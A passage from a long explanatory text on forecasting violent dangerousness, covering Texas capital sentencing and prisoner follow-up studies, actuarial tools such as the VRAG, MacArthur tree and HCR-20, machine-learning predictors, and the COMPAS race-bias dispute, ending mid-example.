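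The majority also relied on a lower court's finding that psychiatric forecasts become much more accurate when a defendant has a pattern of repeated violence. Blackmun accepted that past violence raises the odds of future violence but noted that Texas had shown no such pattern in Barefoot's case. His claim that Holbrook and Grigson had at most a one-in-three chance of being right was weaker, because Monahan's figure could not simply be applied to a murderer in prison, where the base rate was different. Later research suggested that one in three was much too high.

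Texas executed Barefoot in October 1984. The American Psychiatric Association and its Texas branch expelled Grigson in 1995. By then he was famous as "Dr. Death", and VanSickle reports that he testified in 167 capital cases. Grigson had told *Texas Monthly* in 1978 that any man off the street would reach the same conclusions, but that jurors "feel a little better when a psychiatrist says it".

### What the prisoners went on to do

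After an execution, no one can observe whether the prisoner would have been violent later, as predicted. But prisoners often spend years on death row, and some leave it when a court or governor cancels their death sentence. Researchers have used prison records from both groups to check the predictions.

Marquart and colleagues followed 92 people who left death row in Texas between 1974 and 1988, 82 of them by commutation. Most of the commutations followed appeal rulings about jury selection and evidence, so nobody had selected these prisoners as safe, as was also true of the Baxstrom patients. The comparison group was 107 capital murderers who received life sentences after their juries did not find them dangerous. More than 80 percent of each group had no previous conviction for a violent crime.

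The juries had forecast that the former death-row prisoners would be more dangerous than the lifers. The former death-row prisoners spent an average of about six years in the general prison population. They had 1.6 recorded serious violent offences per 100 prisoners per year, compared with 2.6 for the lifers and 11.7 for the whole Texas prison system in 1986.

Two of the 92 killed again. Noe Beltran and other gang members murdered a fellow prisoner in 1988. Kenneth Stogsdill left prison in 1980 and moved to California, where a court convicted him in 1985 of killing and dismembering someone. The murder resembled the one for which Texas had sentenced him to death.

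One comparison was slightly better for the juries. Nineteen defendants whom juries had called dangerous received life sentences because the jurors had answered no to another question. Four of the 19 (21 percent) were violent in prison, compared with 12 percent of the 85 whom juries had said were not dangerous. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, but with only four violent men in the first group, the difference could easily be chance.

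Later studies followed more people for longer. In 2004 the psychologist John Edens and the Texas Defender Service, a non-profit law firm that works on capital cases, studied 155 prisoners whom prosecution experts had called dangerous. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Study Points to Unreliability of Future Dangerousness Predictions in Texas* (2025), eight of the prisoners committed a serious assault and none killed again. Thirty-one had no disciplinary record at all, and some of the others had broken rules by keeping food, lottery tickets or too many sheets in their cells.

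Mark Cunningham and colleagues (2011) studied 111 Texans whom juries had called dangerous and who later left death row. In *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence*, Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham (2013) present those results in a table alongside an earlier study of federal prisoners and their own research in Oregon, where juries answer the same question as in Texas. The table covers only people flagged as dangerous.

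| Prisoners | Flagged by | People | Average follow-up | What counted | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2004 study | Prosecution experts | 155 | 8 to 22 years, by subgroup | Injury needing more than first aid | 8 (5 percent) |
| Texas, 2011 study | Juries | 111 | 18.3 years | Injury needing more than first aid | 9 (8 percent) |
| Federal prisons, 2009 study | Juries | 34 | 6.1 years | Serious assault | 2 (6 percent) |
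| Oregon, 2013 study | Juries | 78 | 15.3 years for the whole sample | Moderate or worse injury, or three assaults | 8 (10 percent) |

So by these measures, at least nine in ten of the flags were wrong. As with Mossman's metal detector, this alone does not prove a lack of skill, because one also has to look at the people juries did not flag.

In the Oregon study, Reidy and colleagues compared juries' predictions with the prison records of 115 men tried for aggravated murder between 1985 and 2008. Eight of the 78 men flagged as dangerous were violent (10.3 percent), as were four of the 37 who were not flagged (10.8 percent). The only killing was by a man whose jury had not flagged him. The juries had a sensitivity of 67 percent and a false-positive rate of 68 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, meaning that a jury's finding of dangerousness left the odds of violence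 almost unchanged.

The juries' predictions were no more accurate when minor assaults were counted too. Of the men they had flagged as dangerous, 37 percent had committed an assault of some kind, compared with 43 percent of the rest. In the federal study, two of the 34 flagged prisoners committed serious assaults, as did two of the 38 others, although the one prisoner who killed somebody was in the flagged group.

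These samples are too small to rule out a little predictive skill. Reidy and colleagues also disclose that they earn money by testifying about how unlikely prison violence is, though they add that they would lose income if courts stopped asking about future violence. Still, White had trusted juries to separate good forecasts from bad ones, and in Oregon the men whom juries judged dangerous were no more violent than the men they cleared.

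### Whether death row prevented the violence

Guards confine death row inmates more tightly than other prisoners, so a low rate of assault might show only that confinement prevented violence. This is a serious problem for the 2004 study, since Texas had executed 65 of the 155 prisoners and still held 42 on death row. The other 48 had moved to the general prison population. Over an average of 22 years, two of those 48 (4 percent) committed a serious assault, compared with about 6 percent of the prisoners who never left death row.

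All 111 prisoners in the 2011 study had also left death row, and they spent an average of 8.4 years in the general population. None of them killed anyone or caused a life-threatening injury during that time.

Reidy and colleagues found some support for the objection in Oregon, where flagged men who received life sentences were violent about twice as often as flagged men sentenced to death. But 18 of the condemned men later moved to the general population, where they spent an average of almost 14 years, and only one was violent there. The fairest comparison is among men who spent time in the general population, because they lived under similar conditions. Five of the 46 flagged men in that group were violent, as were four of the 37 unflagged men, about 11 percent in both cases.

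Prison may have prevented much more violence than death row did. Texas courts allow jurors to consider what a defendant would do "whether in or out of prison", but prison records cannot show how dangerous these people would have been outside. Marquart and colleagues could trace only 12 former death-row prisoners who were released, including Stogsdill, which is far too few to estimate a rate. Jurors in the 1970s also had reason to worry about release, because some capital murderers with life sentences got parole.

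The objection is weaker today because the alternative to execution in Texas is life without parole. It also does not excuse the psychiatrists, who made explicit forecasts about prison. Grigson said of one defendant, whose sentence Texas later commuted, "No matter where he is, he will kill again."

Richard Coons, a psychiatrist who testified in dozens of capital cases, told VanSickle that the low figures for prison violence were "hogwash". Prison staff do miss some fights, but they are much less likely to miss a murder or an injury that puts someone in hospital, and these were the rarest events.

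### Two murders and ninety-two executions

Someone could accept all these figures and still defend the death sentences. If Texas had executed Beltran and Stogsdill, the two people they later killed would have lived. On this view, those two victims matter more than any number of mistaken forecasts about people who have already committed murder.

Since nobody could tell which two would kill, saving both victims would have required executing all 92 people, or 46 for each murder prevented. The other 90 had not killed again when Marquart and colleagues published their results. Life imprisonment would also have prevented the murder in California, so compared with that policy, the 92 executions would have prevented one additional killing, which took place in prison.

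Even this assumes that Texas could lawfully have carried out the sentences. The state's highest criminal court had overturned Stogsdill's capital conviction for lack of evidence. It had also reversed Beltran's death sentence because the evidence was not enough to predict that he would be dangerous, though he later proved dangerous. Executing everyone whom an expert or jury had flagged would also have meant executing Randall Dale Adams, whom Grigson had predicted would be dangerous. Adams spent time on death row before Texas commuted his sentence. He later went free and, as Marquart and colleagues note, was widely acknowledged to be innocent.

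Texas told its juries to spare murderers who were not a continuing threat, so the forecasts mattered even when the prisoner was guilty. A defender of the death penalty could coherently argue that guilty prisoners deserved to die for their first murder, whatever they would have done later, but that argument makes the forecast irrelevant.

### Race as a stated predictor

Duane Buck shot and killed his former girlfriend and her friend in July 1995. At the sentencing hearing two years later, Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who testified that Buck was more likely to be dangerous because he was black. Overall, Quijano thought Buck would probably not be violent in prison, which is presumably why the defence wanted him, but the jury voted for death.

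In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Buck. It held that no competent defense lawyer would have introduced evidence that his client's race made him more likely to be violent, and that without it at least one juror might reasonably have voted differently. Texas had argued that the jury heard only brief references to race. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses". Buck later received a life sentence.

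Marquart and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1989. They thought jurors might benefit from hearing how often earlier juries had overpredicted violence. But if courts admitted group statistics to help defendants, a prosecutor might offer figures showing that one racial group reoffended more often than another. Even accurate figures would make a defendant's life depend partly on what other people had done.

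Excluding race from testimony does not stop it from affecting sentences. VanSickle cites a study from Buck's appeal that covered Harris County, where a jury had sentenced him to death. Between 1992 and 1999, prosecutors there were three and a half times as likely to seek the death penalty against black defendants as against white ones, and juries were more than twice as likely to impose it. The Oregon juries showed no such gap in their forecasts, flagging 70 percent of the white defendants and 67 percent of the black ones as dangerous.

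### The Texas question in 2026

Texas juries still answer the question that Barefoot's jury answered. If they say yes, they now also consider whether mitigating circumstances justify a life sentence. In *William George Davis v. The State of Texas* (2026), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals unanimously upheld the death sentence of a nurse who had murdered hospital patients by injecting air into their arteries.

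Davis had no previous convictions and argued that his crimes were "context-specific". The argument has some force as a forecast, since he would not be caring for intensive-care patients in prison. The judges answered that a rational jury could still find him dangerous, given how many people he had attacked and how carefully he had planned the attacks. Whether a rational jury could reach that finding is the usual test on appeal, and it does not require anyone to check how earlier forecasts turned out.

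Davis also complained that the trial judge had never told the jury what "a probability" meant. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals repeated its long-standing view that judges need not define it. Without a definition, the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a one-in-ten chance is enough, then on the Oregon figures both the men juries flagged as dangerous and the men they cleared qualified, so the question cannot separate the two groups. If the term means "more likely than not", the follow-up studies suggest that "yes" is nearly always the wrong answer for a defendant serving life in prison.

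A unanimous yes can also hide a good deal of doubt. Law.co's *Chavez, Facundo v. the State of Texas* (2026) reproduces an August 2026 opinion about a man who killed a sheriff's deputy. On the first afternoon of deliberations, the jurors told the judge they were split six to six. Sixteen minutes later they reported nine to three for yes, and by the next morning they were unanimous. They then deadlocked over mitigation, but the judge told them to keep deliberating and they eventually chose death. If they had failed to agree, the judge would have had to impose life without parole. The appeal court upheld the sentence.

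The use of experts has changed most. In 2010 the Texas court found Coons's method of predicting danger unreliable, and VanSickle reports that by 2016 juries rarely heard from witnesses who relied on hypothetical questions. Prosecutors more often present a list of the defendant's past misconduct and leave the forecast to the jury. The Texas court still lists psychiatric evidence and character evidence among the factors jurors may consider. In another case, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals (2025) held that the First Amendment did not bar testimony about a defendant's political beliefs as evidence of future danger.

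Meier told VanSickle that a non-expert could not answer the question he had helped to write. Coons, who had answered it for juries many times, told her there was "no credible way" to answer it with a high degree of likelihood.

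## Clinicians against formulas: what better methods gained and where they stopped

Formulas for predicting crime are older than the Texas statute or the Baxstrom ruling. In 1926 escaping prisoners murdered a deputy warden in Illinois, and police who searched his office found that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission of experts to propose reforms. One member, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, wrote the part of its 1928 report that contained the first parole formula any state adopted.

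Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, including age, work record and type of offence, and gave every factor the same weight. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, point out that the list also included race or nationality, "mental age" and social types such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Nearly all the facts dated from around the time of sentencing. The only factor that covered a man's conduct after that was his record of punishments in prison, so he could do little to improve his score.

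Stevenson and Cox trace this design to eugenic criminology, the theory that crime comes mostly from people with inborn defects. Its followers wanted parole boards to release "normal" offenders early and hold the supposedly incorrigible for as long as the law allowed. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, although most of his research was about the social causes of crime. Stevenson and Cox concede that the early writers on parole formulas rarely stated a eugenic purpose, and that judges who rely on intuition can follow the same logic. Their case is more convincing about the choice of facts than about the arithmetic, which works the same way whatever facts are used.

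Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, wanted scores that could change. He argued for measuring prisoners' attitudes so that a parole board could tell when somebody was ready for release. He also worked out a list of "hunch" factors, including an excessive interest in clothes, with Nathan Leopold, a murderer held at Joliet prison. Illinois remained the only state with a parole formula until the 1960s.

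### Meehl's comparison and the reviews that followed

A year before his paper with Rosen on base rates, Paul Meehl published a book on whether experts or formulas predict better. In all but one of the 20 studies he reviewed, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021).

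Later researchers repeated the comparison on a larger scale with meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis. Monahan notes in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* (2006) that clinicians did better in only eight of the 136. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies in 2006, and a summary by Palo Alto University gives the formulas' advantage as 13 percent overall and 17 percent for violent or criminal behaviour.

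These gains are modest, and Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence "not overwhelming". Many of the comparisons were close to a tie, but a tie still favors the formula because an expert costs far more.

Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. The same facts always produce the same score, whereas a psychiatrist may weigh a drinking problem heavily one day and lightly another. People seem good at noticing relevant facts but much worse at combining them. The exact weights matter surprisingly little. In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that even formulas with random weights could beat expert judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. This may be why Burgess's equal weights lasted so long.

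A formula is also built from the recorded outcomes of earlier people, while clinicians seldom find out about their false positives. Viljoen and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople matched a commercial risk tool when they learned after each case whether they had been right. When another team withheld this feedback, the tools did better than the laypeople. Clinicians came closer to the formulas' accuracy when they knew the base rates, and did especially badly when they had only an interview.

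Meehl allowed for one exception. Suppose a formula gives a man a high probability of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that no formula will include them, yet one is decisive when it happens. Similarly, a psychiatrist might learn that a low-scoring patient has bought a gun and named a victim. But an expert who may override the formula has to recognise real exceptions without seeing them where there are none.

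The evidence on violence is weaker than the totals suggest. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine reviews that compared clinical judgement of offending with structured methods, along with 46 of the studies behind them. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 41 had a high risk of bias. Only 15 looked at clinicians' explicit judgements of risk, while 19 inferred the judgement from a legal decision, such as a recommendation for release. Mossman also criticised the early research for this. The two methods were tested under different conditions as well. Working professionals usually made the unstructured judgements as part of their jobs, while researchers produced all the structured ratings.

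The same research group then looked for studies that tested both methods directly. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025) covers 31 of these, with 45,673 judgements, and finds that the tools' total scores predicted violence significantly better than unstructured judgement did. So the formulas' advantage holds for violence too, but unstructured judgement often did only slightly better than chance.

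### Emergency-room forecasts

Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner gave clinicians a fairer test in 1993. They asked psychiatrists and nurses in the emergency room of a large hospital which patients might be violent over the next six months. After the patients went home, the researchers asked them about violence and checked official records. Monahan reports that 53 percent of the patients who had worried the staff were later violent, compared with 36 percent of those who had not.

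More than half of the flags were therefore right, well above Monahan's one in three. Much of the improvement came from the base rate, because violence was common among these patients and the researchers counted incidents that never reached the police. If the flagged and unflagged groups were the same size, the staff flagged about 60 percent of the violent patients and 42 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

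The staff predicted violence much better for men than for women. Their forecasts about women were no better than chance because, Steadman explains, they underestimated how often the women would be violent. The women were violent at least as often as the men. The staff had probably assumed that women commit far less violence, which is true in the general population but was not true of these patients.

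Clinicians may still notice things that a formula misses. Buchanan (2008) cites evidence in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* that clinicians' judgements have some predictive value even when they do not know whether a patient has been violent before. Because formulas depend so heavily on past behaviour, he thinks they will never detect most people who become violent for the first time.

### How the VRAG produces a score

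The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, does not allow a final judgement. Its developers coded about 50 facts from the files of more than 600 men at a maximum-security hospital in Ontario, all of whom had faced serious criminal charges. They then recorded which men, over an average of about seven years in the community, faced a new charge for violence or returned to the institution for an act that could have led to one. Twelve facts proved useful enough to include in the guide.

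An answer adds one point for every five percentage points by which the rate of violence among men with that answer was above the whole group's rate, and subtracts one for every five percentage points below it. Schizophrenia, for example, subtracts 3 points because those patients' rate was roughly 15 percentage points below the group's.

| Fact | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Psychopathy Checklist, a rating of traits such as callousness | −5 (4 or lower) | +12 (35 or higher) |
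| Problems at elementary school | −1 (none) | +5 (severe) |
| Age at the offence | −5 (39 or older) | +2 (26 or younger) |
| Lived with both parents until 16 | −2 (yes) | +3 (no) |
| Personality disorder | −2 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Record of non-violent crime | −2 (none) | +3 (long) |
| Failed an earlier conditional release | 0 (no) | +3 (yes) |
| Schizophrenia | −3 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| Injury to the victim | −2 (death) | +2 (slight or none) |
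| Ever married | −2 (yes) | +1 (no) |
| History of alcohol problems | −1 (none) | +2 (extensive) |
| Female victim | −1 (yes) | +1 (no) |

The total can range from −26 to +38, and it places the person in one of nine bins, most of them seven points wide. Some results are surprising. A married man of 45 with schizophrenia who killed his wife gets −13 points on the five items that cover his age, marriage, diagnosis and victim. A single man of 22 without schizophrenia who shoved another man and did not hurt him gets +7 on the same items. The killer scores 20 points lower on these items, a difference of almost three bins.

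Monahan stresses that a risk factor is only something that comes before the outcome and is correlated with it. The link between schizophrenia and lower risk is therefore not a moral judgement, and it does not mean that schizophrenia prevents violence. The men in the sample were all in a secure hospital or had gone there for assessment, so those with schizophrenia were at lower risk compared with men who had other conditions that lead there, such as a personality disorder.

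The developers later tested the VRAG on 467 other male forensic patients (people in psychiatric care because of a crime). Of those in the lowest bin, 11 percent committed new violence, compared with 42 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the ninth. Across more than 60 replications, the AUC has averaged about 0.72.

Such results are less impressive once someone has to choose a cutoff. Buchanan describes a validation in which the VRAG had an AUC of 0.75, with a sensitivity of 73 percent and a false-positive rate of 37 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. If a tenth of the patients would be violent, a hospital would have to detain between five and six flagged patients to prevent one from being violent, compared with ten if it chose patients at random. To prevent one serious assault, at a base rate of 3.6 percent, it would have to detain about 15. Raising the sensitivity by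 a fifth would reduce that number only to 13.

The VRAG also shares a weakness with Burgess's table. Every item concerns the past or a lasting trait, and even age is recorded as the person's age at the offence. A man who offended at 25 still gets the same two points for his age when he is 60, even though violence declines steeply with age. Steadman objects that such fixed factors give clinicians nothing to treat. They also give patients almost no way to lower their scores.

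### The MacArthur classification tree

In the MacArthur study, Steadman, Monahan and their colleagues followed patients discharged from ordinary psychiatric wards. They assessed 134 possible risk factors and interviewed the patients in the community every ten weeks. They also interviewed someone who knew each patient well, usually a relative, and checked police and hospital records. Of 939 patients, 18.6 percent were violent within 20 weeks of discharge.

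The researchers then built a classification tree. With the VRAG, the assessor collects the same twelve facts about everybody and adds up the points. With a tree, everybody gets the same first question, but the answer determines the next one. Someone with serious past arrests might next be asked about drug use, and someone with no arrests about violent fantasies. The questions continue until the person reaches a final group whose past members have a known rate of violence. Two people can therefore end up in high-risk groups for different reasons.

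The team called a group high-risk if its rate was at least twice the average (about 37 percent) and low-risk if its rate was no more than half the average (about 9 percent). They deliberately left patients between the two unclassified because they agreed with Saleem Shah, an early critic of dangerousness predictions, that any method which tried to classify everybody would have modest success at best. The tree placed 72.6 percent of the patients in a high-risk or low-risk group. The four low-risk groups had rates between 2.7 and 7.4 percent and averaged 5 percent. The three high-risk groups had rates between 39.2 and 52.7 percent and averaged 45 percent.

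A patient in a high-risk group was thus about nine times as likely to be violent as one in a low-risk group. This is an achievement for ordinary patients, and a hospital could use the groups to decide who needs frequent visits after discharge. But 55 percent of the high-risk patients were not violent during the 20 weeks, even though the researchers had looked hard for violence that official records miss.

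The team later turned the method into software that sorts patients into five classes, with violence rates of 1, 8, 26, 56 and 76 percent. Only 7 percent of the patients were in the top class. All these figures come from the patients whose data the researchers used to build the model, so some of the patterns behind them were probably coincidences that would not recur in other patients.

A test on new patients in 2005 confirmed this. The researchers expected violence from 1 percent of the low-risk group and 64 percent of the high-risk group. The actual figures were 9 and 35 percent, with the second rising to 49 percent under a slightly wider definition of violence. Buchanan gives the AUC as 0.63 or 0.70, depending on the definition. The software still separated the two groups, but its probabilities were far too extreme. A judge who heard "64 percent" would have thought violence more likely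 than not, although about two in three of these patients were not violent under the strict definition.

In 1984 the law professor Christopher Slobogin estimated that neither clinicians nor formulas could identify a group whose members had more than a 40 to 50 percent chance of committing serious assault. Monahan thought in 2006 that formulas had improved significantly since then, but the results for the new patients were still close to Slobogin's limit.

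### Structured judgement and the HCR-20

The HCR-20 tries to combine a formula's consistency with a clinician's ability to notice exceptional facts that a formula would miss, so it leaves the final judgement to the assessor. Ten of its items are historical, such as previous violence and employment problems. Five are clinical and describe the person's present state, including lack of insight and impulsivity. The other five cover future circumstances, such as stress, weak personal support and plans that are unlikely to work.

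Early results were encouraging. In one study of discharged psychiatric patients, 11 percent of those with the lowest scores were violent or threatened violence over about two years, compared with 75 percent of those with the highest. In *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, Douglas and colleagues (2003) followed 100 people whom courts had found not guilty because of a mental disorder. The assessors' final judgements of low, moderate or high risk predicted violence moderately well or better, and different assessors agreed fairly often.

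Chevalier (2017) tested whether discretion helps by comparing final judgements with simple totals of the items in 69 samples with 10,871 people. The final judgements had an average AUC of 0.701 and the totals 0.698, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinical judgement did no measurable harm, although the VRAG's developers had warned that it would contaminate a good formula. It also did not make the forecasts noticeably more accurate on average, though the final judgements in the study by Douglas and colleagues did add some predictive power of their own.

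Larger reviews found the same modest accuracy for both kinds of tool. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, examined 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals. When they pooled the larger independent tests, the second version of the HCR-20 and the VRAG both had an AUC of 0.69. The HCR-20's ten historical items alone had an AUC of 0.72. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that the ten clinical and future items improved the forecasts.

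Of the 50 studies, 49 had a high risk of bias, and only one reported whether the predicted probabilities were correct. Thirty years after Lidz's study, researchers still knew little about predicting women's violence. Women made up 12 percent of the participants, and the two studies of women alone each had fewer than 100 patients. The tools typically did worse in those two studies than in the mostly male samples.

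The third version of the HCR-20 had disappointing results in England and Wales. Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, followed 409 people who had left medium-secure hospitals. About 14 percent were violent in the first six months and 12.5 percent in the next six. The total score on the historical items had an AUC of 0.60, and the item for previous violence had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

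That seems to contradict a century of research in which past violence is among the best predictors. This is probably because hospitals had detained all these patients after violent or criminal behaviour. A history that nearly all of them share cannot separate the dangerous from the harmless. Buchanan describes this as a general problem with testing tools on people already selected as dangerous, though courts most want forecasts about these same people.

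Coid's team found much stronger associations when they compared violence with the patient's condition during the same six months. The total score on the clinical items then had an AUC of 0.82, up from 0.67 when they used it to predict violence in the following six months. Violent thoughts and emotional instability can come and go in weeks, so a rating may be out of date before it is useful. But the 0.82 does not measure prediction, because the researchers could not tell whether the symptoms came before the violence. Staff who remembered an assault may also have described the patient's state of mind more negatively.

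Coid and colleagues add that only one randomised trial had tested whether using a structured tool reduces violence, and it found no reduction. In a 2012 review of 73 samples, Seena Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using risk tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release, according to National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

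### Applying a group's rate to one person

Hart, Michie and Cooke's 2007 attack on actuarial tools, which Skeem and Monahan answered with the two revolvers, relied on a calculation. Suppose that 42 of 100 people in a risk category became violent. Because the sample is limited, the true rate for people of this kind could be somewhat higher or lower, and a standard formula gives a 95 percent range of about 33 to 52 percent. Hart and his colleagues wanted the range for an individual, so they put a group size of one into the same formula. The range then becomes about 4 to 93 percent, which seems too wide to be useful.

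Mossman and the statistician Thomas Sellke replied that the second calculation makes no sense. The formula measures how precisely a sample estimates a rate, and a sample of one person can only produce a rate of 0 or 100 percent, not 42 percent. The VRAG's developers also rejected the argument. Buchanan records that most researchers continued to test these tools with the statistics they would use elsewhere in medicine.

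The critics were right about the formula. An individual's outcome is uncertain even when the group's rate is known exactly, but a probability of 42 percent already expresses that uncertainty, so no second margin of error is needed.

A better objection is that the group's rate may be wrong for the person in question. Everyone belongs to many groups, so the same patient could be in a middle bin of the VRAG and a high-risk branch of the MacArthur tree, and neither method provides a way to choose between the two figures. Rates also vary between hospitals and decades. When researchers applied the MacArthur software to new patients, its high-risk figure was off by 15 to 29 percentage points, far more than the nine or ten that sampling error would explain in the example above. An expert witness who quotes a percentage from a manual should therefore know how accurate it has been for people like the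 defendant, in places like the one where he will live.

### The plateau and machine learning

Mossman found an average AUC of 0.67 for clinicians in four studies from the 1970s. The pooled AUC for the VRAG and the HCR-20 in 2023 was 0.69. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the populations and definitions of violence differed and one of Mossman's four results was doubtful. Direct comparisons favour the tools, but fifty years of work improved prediction much less than one might have hoped.

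Buchanan suspected as early as 2008 that accuracy was near its limit. Forecasts had improved only slightly since 1970, even though research methods had improved enormously, with better records, repeated interviews and carefully chosen risk factors. Combining several instruments did not seem to help either. He suggests that violence may be partly random even for a given individual, since a fight can depend on who walks into a bar. If so, rerunning the same six months would produce a partly different group of violent patients, and no method could predict violence perfectly, however much it recorded about each patient beforehand.

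Machine learning offered a way to test this pessimism, because a neural network can find complicated combinations of facts that a points table misses. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies that reported 40 machine learning models, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. Results at the top of that range would be a breakthrough if they held up in practice.

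There is little reason to think it would. Only three studies tested a model on people from another place or period, and one of those reported that its models did not transfer well. Thirty-one studies had a high risk of bias. By the reviewers' standard, a complex model needs at least 20 violent people in its data for every fact it uses, but half the models had fewer than ten. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its own sample, as the MacArthur trees did. In six studies, the facts used in the forecast may also have been part of the definition of the outcome, which would make success almost automatic.

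Some samples also differed greatly from the population in which anyone would use the model. In the two studies of extremism, 1,420 of the 2,328 people had the outcome, or 61 percent. The base rate is much lower among people whom an agency might realistically screen. The six studies of violent crime in general were more realistic, with 6,424 violent people among 979,428, or about 0.7 percent. At that rate, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 150 to be right half the time, whereas the VRAG's ratio was 2 in Buchanan's example.

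So no one has yet shown that machine learning can break the plateau, though Kozhevnikova and colleagues think it may still help with very complex data. They recommend forecasts that update as a patient's condition changes, which would address the problem that Coid's team found. They also want clinicians and computer scientists to work together more often. Studies led by clinicians tended to have weaker statistics, while the better studies led by computer scientists often did not set out to solve a clinical problem.

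Five of the 38 studies used software that reads text, such as police reports or medical records, and one of them adapted BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Reading case notes could in principle overcome a basic limitation of formulas, because the notes may include facts that no checklist covers, such as a gun or a named victim. But such facts are rare, so the training data will contain few examples of each. Case notes also contain their writers' opinions, so a model trained on them will partly learn which patients worried the staff, and could easily repeat the emergency-room clinicians' mistake about women.

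## Risk scores for criminal defendants: COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

Most of the formulas in American courts are far simpler than the machine-learning models that researchers have tested for predicting violence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on judges and risk tools and found only one real-world user of advanced machine learning, the Pennsylvania parole board. Most other tools add up points, much as Burgess did in the 1920s. Pollanen estimates that courts use them before trial on more than a million defendants a year.

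COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses 137 questions that defendants are asked after arrest, including whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software scores the risks of reoffending, violence and missing court from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The company keeps the formula secret. Judges have used the scores to decide who can go home before trial, who gets drug treatment instead of prison, and how long a sentence should be.

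The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is much simpler than COMPAS, and its formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development, and dozens of jurisdictions use it when a judge first decides whether to release someone after an arrest. Court staff can fill it in from records. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, mainly convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or sex. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of any new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these results into a recommendation about release, bail and supervision, which the judge may ignore.

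### The dispute over COMPAS and race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed over two years in Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. As described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters matched the scores to court records and looked for new offences within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

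| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| False-positive rate | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Flags that were right (PPV) | 63 percent | 59 percent |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

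Northpointe replied that a flag meant nearly the same thing in both groups, since 63 percent of flagged black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp called ProPublica's statistics faulty and found that COMPAS was well calibrated by race, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whether black or white. Northpointe also complained that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false-positive rate. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap grew, and black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

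ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged, while Northpointe counted how many of the flagged people reoffended. A judge who sees only the score needs Northpointe's figure, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about ProPublica's.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* added that the likelihood ratio was lower for black defendants. A higher score multiplied their odds of reoffending by only 1.6, compared with 2.2 for white defendants. This was a fair criticism, but ProPublica wrongly concluded from it that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. Its own figures show that the black defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend, because they started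 from higher odds.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters built their data set. The error inflated the overall two-year rate of reoffending to 45.1 percent, when it should have been 36.2 percent. ProPublica's positive predictive values are therefore too high. Correcting the error hardly changes the false-positive rates, because they depend only on the people who did not reoffend.

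### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 40 will. In both groups, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| True positives | 30 | 24 |
| False positives | 20 | 16 |
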